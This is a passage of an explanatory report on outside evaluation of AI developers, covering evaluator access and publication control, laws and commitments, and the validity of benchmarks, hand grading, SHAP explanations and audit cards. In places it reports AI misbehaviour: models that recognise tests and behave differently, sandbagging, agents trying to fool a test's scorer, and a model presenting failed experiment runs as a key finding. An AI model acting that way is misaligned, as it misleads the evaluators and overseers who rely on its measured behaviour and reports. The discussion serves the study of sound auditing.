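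Evaluators' right to publish soon became contentious. Amodei had said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the negotiations who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees observe the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. A third person told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

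*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to two sources, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over publication until at least 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic responded that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, but that it usually removes confidential details and lets evaluators say when it has made large cuts.

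The sources are anonymous, but the companies' own replies confirm that each keeps some control over what is published. Anthropic's reply does not mention that it held a veto over publication of METR's reviews in March and May 2026, although it did not use it. Some control is defensible, since a report that explains exactly how to evade a company's monitoring would help attackers. It is harder to settle who should decide whether a detail is a trade secret or just embarrassing. If only the company decides, readers have to trust the organisation being assessed.

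Payment is another unresolved problem. According to Stan, Anthropic named Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays Faculty, and acknowledged when it announced the arrangement that evaluation should not work this way. The Decoder reports, however, that Anthropic wants the law to require at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to the developer. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from shopping for a lenient one.

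OpenAI announced its first pilots on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with four organisations: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, and Goodfire, which studies models' internals. The pilots are narrower than the access Altman promised:

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls. Their access has a defined scope. They may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work, a right that Apollo considers essential.
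- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, to find out how well they detect behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described OpenAI's programme as much more restrictive than employee-level access. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for its choice of evaluators and for acting voluntarily, but concluded in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the pilots do not fulfil Altman's pledge. In December, Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The limits could prevent the team from reaching a definitive finding. Apollo had secured the right to discuss its conditions, so readers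 learned of the limits during the pilot and can take them into account when the results appear.

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that opponents have attacked several AI evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long campaigned about the dangers of AI. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes broader questions about the field's independence and the state of its science. An evaluator's sympathies and its dependence on companies could bias its findings in opposite directions, so a single safeguard such as disclosing income would address only part of the problem. Employing several evaluators with different backgrounds would help more, but few organisations are qualified to do this work.

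### What laws and commitments secure

As of December 2026, most deep access to AI developers depends on contracts that the companies could have declined to sign. The main laws and commitments secure some of this access.

| Source of the duty | What a company must do or has promised | What this secures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Have qualified, independent outside evaluators test its models, if it has signed the code | Some access to models | How deep the access goes, and whether it extends to staff, records and internal monitoring |
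| Illinois SB 315 | Publish a safety framework, and hire a third party every year to audit compliance | A yearly outside check | Which systems, records and employees the auditor may examine |
| California SB 53 | Send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months | Information for a state office | Whether any outsider can check the assessments |
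| White House accord | Hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 | The appointment of an auditor | What the auditor may see, test or publish |
| Chief executives' pledges | Give embedded evaluators access like an employee's | Potentially models, systems, staff and records | The details, which each company negotiates |

The EU code and Illinois's SB 315 complement each other. The EU requires model testing, which a company could do without letting anyone interview the staff who answer alerts. SB 315 requires an audit of compliance, and an auditor would naturally use records and interviews for that. According to Charnock and colleagues, SB 315 also requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. But each company writes its own framework, so if a company promises only to review alerts within a month,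 an auditor could confirm that it kept the promise even though its agents were poorly supervised.

Neither requirement clearly secures white-box access, and neither guarantees the combination of tests, interviews and records that METR used. California's reports cover the right subject, the risks of using AI internally, but the companies write the reports themselves.

The White House accord is the newest commitment. Officials met its six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) on 3 December to set the deadline, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that describes the accord as nonbinding. The auditors will be contractors under the stricter definition because the companies will hire them. A company could probably meet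 the deadline with anything from a three-week test of one model to a permanent team in its offices.

Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January, after the companies have hired their auditors. The first auditors may therefore sign contracts before they know which standards they will check. If those contracts fix the auditors' access, an auditor could find in February that a standard concerns how staff respond to alerts, but that the contract covers only tests of the model.

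## Whether audit measurements mean what they are taken to mean

An auditor with a generous contract and full access can still measure the wrong thing. Suppose the screener's vendor advertises that its language model scored 92% on a reading comprehension benchmark (a fixed set of test questions), and an auditor who has interviewed recruiters reports that human oversight of the screener is weak. Both findings may be accurate records of the test and the interviews, but an employer also needs to know whether a model with that score reads job applications well and whether the recruiters really miss the screener's mistakes.

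### Reliability and validity

People who design school tests have long dealt with the same problem. *The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, 2026) describes reliability as precision, meaning that a reliable test gives the same result when repeated. A test is valid if it measures what its designers intend. Different markers would agree on a pupil's score on a ten-word spelling test, but the test would cover only a small part of the pupil's ability to write.

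Writing ability, fairness, honesty and oversight are constructs, properties that nobody can observe directly. An auditor has to choose something observable to represent a construct, and construct validity is how well that choice represents it. Medical costs, for example, were a poor stand-in for patients' need for extra care. A result has external validity if it also holds for people, places and times outside the study.

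*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) follows Wallach and colleagues in treating AI evaluation as a social science measurement problem. The same checks therefore apply to a number reported by a vendor and to an interviewer's judgement.

| | Benchmark score of 92% | Finding that oversight is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Does the model score about the same if the auditor repeats the test or rewords the questions? | Does a second auditor with the same interviews and records reach the same verdict? |
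| Construct validity | Do the questions require the skills that reading an application requires, such as working out a career from a list of dates? | Does "weak" mean that recruiters miss mistakes, or only that they dislike the software? |
| External validity | Would the model do as well on real applications, with their odd layouts and spelling errors? | Is oversight also weak at offices the auditor didn't visit, and in busier months? |

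An auditor can test the judgement with numbers. Suppose the auditor slips 40 wrongly rejected applications into each office's ordinary work and counts how many of the rejections recruiters overturn. If the offices judged to have weak oversight overturn four and the others overturn 25, the interviews probably identified a real difference in oversight. If all the offices overturn about 25, the auditor may have mistaken complaints about the software for poor oversight.

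A low override rate is also an ambiguous measure of human oversight. If recruiters overrule only 1% of the screener's rejections, they may be inattentive, or the screener may rarely be wrong. The planted applications would help to distinguish these explanations, as would asking recruiters how they decide.

Poor reliability also limits how well a measurement can predict anything. Reliability can be expressed as a number from 0 to 1, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences. Random error then shrinks the correlation between two measurements:

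observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

If benchmark scores have a reliability of 0.64, managers' ratings of the screener's work have a reliability of 0.81, and the true correlation between the two is 0.8, the auditor will observe a correlation of only 0.8 × √(0.64 × 0.81), or about 0.58. Repeating the benchmark would reduce random error, but it wouldn't help if the questions tested the wrong skill.

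### Problems with benchmarks

The research group Epoch AI runs and reviews benchmarks. By October 2026, it had rated one benchmark "Verified" and three "Flawed", and four more lacked enough information for a verdict (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Eight benchmarks are too few to show how common flaws are, but an auditor shouldn't assume that a published benchmark has passed such a review.

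If a model saw a benchmark's questions, or discussions of them, during training, it can score well from memory, which makes the score weaker evidence of skill. One remedy is to test the model on newer material. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a hacking test that the company built from software vulnerabilities of the previous three months. The model did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the improvement probably didn't come from memory of older material.

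Epoch tried a similar check with the video game *Slay the Spire*, which is nearly ten years old. GPT-6 Astra won 17% of games at the hardest difficulty, and 35% at the hardest difficulty of the 2026 sequel. This suggests that the model wasn't relying only on training data about the original. But the sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the difference between the two win rates doesn't measure how much that data helped.

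Combining benchmarks into one index can also hide a model's weakness in a particular skill. The Epoch Capabilities Index summarises a model's results on many benchmarks. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index, but trailed by 164 to 167 in software engineering. Someone choosing between them for programming work by the overall index alone would have picked the model that scored lower in software engineering. Mantell and Stewart give GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 169, so anyone comparing two models also needs to take both scores from the same edition of the index.

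### Grading real work by hand

Epoch has also tested models on its own staff's work. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, without human help. Epoch graded the results against a rubric of requirements that it would also apply to an employee's work.

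In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, 17 percentage points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models scored about the same on Epoch's index. None of the six models in this round met Epoch's standard for employees on any task.

A score of 65% does not mean that a model can do 65% of the job. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that the requirements a model meets may be the easier ones, and that Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of the models' work. A model that met 65% of the requirements on every task would therefore have completed none of the tasks. In the October round, for example, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models with word limits so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these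 failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Such a report could meet several requirements and have correct calculations throughout, but its main conclusion would be wrong.

Other measures count only finished work. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI systems can complete entire online freelance projects, such as animations and architectural designs. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. These percentages aren't comparable with Epoch's because the projects differ. But an employer who wants to hand over whole jobs would learn more from this kind of measure than from a score averaged over a rubric.

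Hand grading is a much closer test of whether a model could replace Epoch's researchers, because the tasks are ones that Epoch's employees do and the graders know what Epoch would accept. The index is the better measure of models' general ability across many fields, because it draws on far more evidence. Neither is a good basis for predicting how a model would screen job applicants.

Hand grading is partly subjective. A rubric limits the graders' freedom, but they still have to decide whether a chart is "clear" or an experiment "informative". Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, which describes an earlier trial, calls this kind of evaluation subjective and compares it to safety testing in which experts rate a model's risk. To find out how much the verdict depends on the grader, an auditor could have two people grade the same work without telling them which model or person produced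 it.

The small number of tasks also adds uncertainty. If a round had 11 tasks and the gap between two models typically varied by 25 points from task to task, the 95% interval around an average gap of 17 points would run from about 0 to 34. With only one attempt per task, some of that variation could be luck.

Epoch's choice of tasks also helped produce its headline result. It dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch has since partly automated that work. Removing tasks that models can do keeps a test difficult but also makes it more likely that every model will fail all the remaining tasks. The result is good evidence that models couldn't do these particular tasks, but weaker evidence about the share of Epoch's work they could do.

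### One correct answer or sixteen

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) compared two ways of scoring the same answers. They wrote 136 short questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They added three variants of each, making 544 questions in 136 families, and asked each of 18 models every question six times.

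The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. A stricter score is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in all. The same models averaged 86% on this score.

Small mistakes lower the stricter score sharply. For each question, it uses the chance that four runs picked at random from six are all correct. That chance is 100% if the model answers correctly in all six runs, but only 1 in 3 if it answers correctly in five. The score is the product of these chances across the family, so a model that makes one mistake in 24 answers scores 96% by the ordinary measure and 33% by the strict one.

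If mistakes were random, a model that was right 97% of the time would have a 0.97¹⁶, or 61%, chance of giving 16 correct answers in a row. The leading models did better than this because their mistakes were concentrated on certain questions. GPT-6.2 Astra, which came first with 92.4%, had a 97.9% chance of answering a question correctly at least once in four tries and a 97.5% chance of doing so all four times. It got the same few questions wrong nearly every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never answered correctly and half from answers that varied between runs.

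A benchmark can reliably measure an unreliable model. If a model gets a question right half the time, a good test should consistently measure its accuracy on that question as 50%.

An employer who wants to know how many applications a model will misread needs the single-try score. A score of 97% would mean about 300 misread applications out of 10,000, if the applications were as hard as the questions. The strict score better matches the claim that a model can do a routine task without supervision, because a user who has seen it succeed will expect it to succeed again on a similar case. It also matters for fairness, since two applicants who describe the same career in slightly different words should get the same decision. But the choice of 16 answers is arbitrary, and an auditor should choose a number that suits the job.

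The exam doesn't measure how often models fail at simple tasks that weren't selected for difficulty, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in an earlier group had got it wrong, and they applied a similar rule to the variants. Visual errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on families of text questions but between 64% and 89% on families with images, so the overall score could be misleading for a screener that reads only text.

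People made mistakes too. Four people tried each original question, and the researchers kept only the 136 questions that at least three of them solved. On those questions, 90.8% of individual answers were correct, and all four people solved 86 of them. The researchers didn't ask anyone the same question four times or test people on the variants. The exam therefore shows that models are less consistent than their headline scores suggest, but not whether people would be more consistent than the models.

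An AI model graded the answers. A second model reviewed those marked wrong and flagged only about 3% as possibly acceptable. This check couldn't find wrong answers the grader had marked correct. Kelly and colleagues also counted refusals as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's strict score from 67.4% to 63.0%. That choice makes sense for an employer who needs an answer every time, but less for someone who wants to measure the model's visual ability.

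Claude Fable 5.2 came ninth on this exam with 73.7%, although it had beaten GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 points on Epoch's tasks. The two rankings are compatible, because a model can be good at planning research and bad at counting overlapping keys in a photograph. But a reader who doesn't know what each test measured could call either model "better" by choosing which ranking to cite.

### Models that recognise tests

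An employer can use all these results to predict how models behave in ordinary use only if they behave the same way in tests. A model that recognises a test may behave differently, and some models, such as OpenAI's o3, have written about being evaluated.

Suppose a model breaks a rule in 5% of ordinary runs but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of the auditor's tests. The auditor will observe violations in 1% of test runs (20% × 5%). More tests of the same kind would make the 1% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the real rate of 5%.

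An auditor who knew what share of tests the model recognised could easily correct the estimate, but that share is hard to measure. Counting the transcripts in which the model mentions a test misses those in which it recognised the test without writing about it. The auditor could also show the model a mixture of test transcripts and real ones and ask it which are which. An AUROC well above 0.5 would show that the model can tell them apart when asked, but not that it does so unprompted or acts differently as a result.

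A model that recognises it is being tested doesn't always behave better. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to find out how to fool their test's scorer, and a sandbagging model deliberately performs below its ability. An auditor therefore can't assume that measurements always understate bad behaviour or always overstate ability.

Auditors can make tests more realistic by removing obvious clues that the situation is a test, such as fictional company names and suspiciously convenient evidence of wrongdoing, or by replaying real requests with personal details removed. This works well for common situations but is harder for rare and serious ones, such as an agent discovering that it could switch off its own monitoring. There may be no real examples of these to replay, so the auditor has to invent a situation, which may look artificial.

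An auditor with white-box access could look for the activation pattern that represents "this is a test" and suppress it. If the model then behaved worse, its good behaviour in the original test would be poor evidence of how it behaves in use. But suppressing the pattern might also have other effects. When Sheshadri and colleagues steered models towards honesty, for instance, the models confessed to faults they didn't have.

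**Evidence from deployment.** Records of ordinary use avoid the problem of artificial tests, but reviewers may overlook violations. If they find none in a random sample of 100,000 runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the violation rate is about 3 in 100,000, assuming they notice every violation, or 6 in 100,000 if they notice only half. Auditors get this evidence only after people have been exposed to the risk, and a new version of the model may behave differently. It is also weak evidence about situations that haven't come up yet.

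### What explanation tools explain

Auditors often want to know why a system made a decision, as well as how often it makes bad ones. SHAP, one of the best-known tools for explaining decisions, treats each input to a model as a player in a game. It then applies a rule from game theory for dividing a reward among players who earned it together.

Suppose the average applicant scores 60 on the screener, and one applicant scores 30. SHAP divides the 30-point difference among the applicant's details. To keep the example simple, assume that only two of them matter, a career break and a postcode. If the screener knew only about the career break, the expected score would be 50. If it knew only the postcode, the expected score would be 55. SHAP adds the details in every possible order and averages the effects:

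| Order | Effect of the career break | Effect of the postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Career break first | 60 → 50: −10 | 50 → 30: −20 |
| Postcode first | 55 → 30: −25 | 60 → 55: −5 |
| Average | −17.5 | −12.5 |

The two averages add up to the full 30 points. To calculate them, an auditor needs only black-box access and a set of other applicants for comparison. The screener's 200 fields would give 2²⁰⁰ combinations to try, so for complex models the software usually examines a sample. Two runs may then give slightly different answers, a reliability problem that more computing can reduce.

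The validity problems are harder to fix. With the postcode already known, adding the career break lowered the applicant's score by 25 points, so −17.5 should not be read as the number of points the applicant lost by taking the break. An auditor who wants to know what would have happened without the break should submit the same application without it, as in a paired test.

The result also depends on the comparison group. The career break matters a great deal when the applicant is compared with the average of all applicants, but it might not seem to matter at all when the comparison includes only people who took similar breaks. Both explanations can be correct, so an audit report needs to state which group the auditor used.

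The software's results can also mislead when inputs are correlated. To work out what the screener would do without knowing about the career break, the software has to fill in that field with some value. If it uses values from random applicants, it may create impossible people, such as someone with ten years of continuous employment and a five-year gap. A dishonest company could design a model that treats such applicants fairly and real ones unfairly. If the software uses only realistic combinations, it may attribute part of the effect to a field that the model ignores but that is correlated with one it uses.

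SHAP is therefore better for choosing what to investigate than for proving discrimination. A large effect from postcodes is a good reason to run paired tests and ask an engineer why the system uses postcodes. If other inputs carry the same information as ethnicity, a small effect from ethnicity proves little. Even a perfect account of how the screener uses a career break would not show whether an employer should count it against an applicant.

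### Audit cards

Readers can judge how far to trust a finding only if the auditors report how they reached it. Staufer and colleagues propose an "audit card", a standard summary that can be a separate document or part of a longer report. The card covers six subjects, and auditors should explain their choices, assumptions and limitations throughout.

The researchers reviewed 25 papers to decide what the card should contain, then scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems, published between 2023 and 2025. On each subject, a report scored 2 for a thorough account, 1 for a minimal one and 0 for none. The researchers use "audit" loosely, since 13 of the 20 reports came from the companies that developed the models.

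| Subject | Possible entry for the screener | Average score, from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who the auditors are | Two statisticians and a former recruiter, none of whom has worked for the vendor | 0.75 |
| What they evaluated | Version 3.2 with this employer's pass mark; the results expire if either changes | 1.25 |
| How they evaluated it | 1,000 paired applications, 24 interviews, and a definition of "weak oversight" | 1.15 |
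| Access and resources | Black-box access to a test copy for six weeks; no individual-level data | 0.35 |
| Integrity | The employer chose the auditor from three bids and paid a fixed fee | 0.15 |
| Review | An outside statistician checked the analysis; readers can send corrections | 1.10 |

The average across all subjects and principles was 0.86. Most reports described the tests and acknowledged some limitations, but only seven stated what access or other resources the evaluators had. Twelve gave some account of the evaluators' expertise, and only three described their background. Three gave details about how the organisation had selected people or about their contracts or conflicts of interest, but these details mostly concerned people hired to provide a human comparison, not the evaluators. Four mentioned a review or quality check before publication.

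A finding of no dangerous abilities is much stronger evidence if the evaluators had three months and could fine-tune the model than if they had three days and an ordinary user account. If the report omits how much time and access they had, readers can't judge how strong the evidence is.

Reports from the same organisation sometimes scored differently. Four from Google DeepMind ranged from 0.56 to 1.44. Reports by outside evaluators averaged 0.98 and those by developers 0.80, a small difference in a small sample. The survey ends in February 2025, so it does not include METR's 2026 reviews, many of which describe the reviewers' access and the company's power over publication.

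Rules did little to encourage disclosure. Of 21 laws, standards and company policies that Staufer and colleagues examined, eight called for information about the integrity of the process and only two called for information about access. Ojewale and colleagues point out that only 7% of respondents to Costanza-Chock and colleagues' survey used a standardised framework for their whole audit. When auditors follow different procedures and don't describe them, readers can't easily tell whether conflicting findings come from differences in the systems or in the methods.

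Thorough reporting takes time, which burdens small organisations. The ten experts Staufer and colleagues interviewed added that policymakers tend to read evaluation reports only at a high level, so a short summary may be more useful to them than a full technical account.

An audit can have a complete card and still be poor. The survey measured disclosure, so a report could earn full marks for review by stating and justifying that nobody had reviewed the work. Readers may also be unable to check the card's entries. But some omissions would be easy to fix. None of the 20 reports stated what would make its results out of date, such as further training or a new use. The screener's auditor could add one sentence telling employers that the audit no longer applies once the vendor replaces the model.
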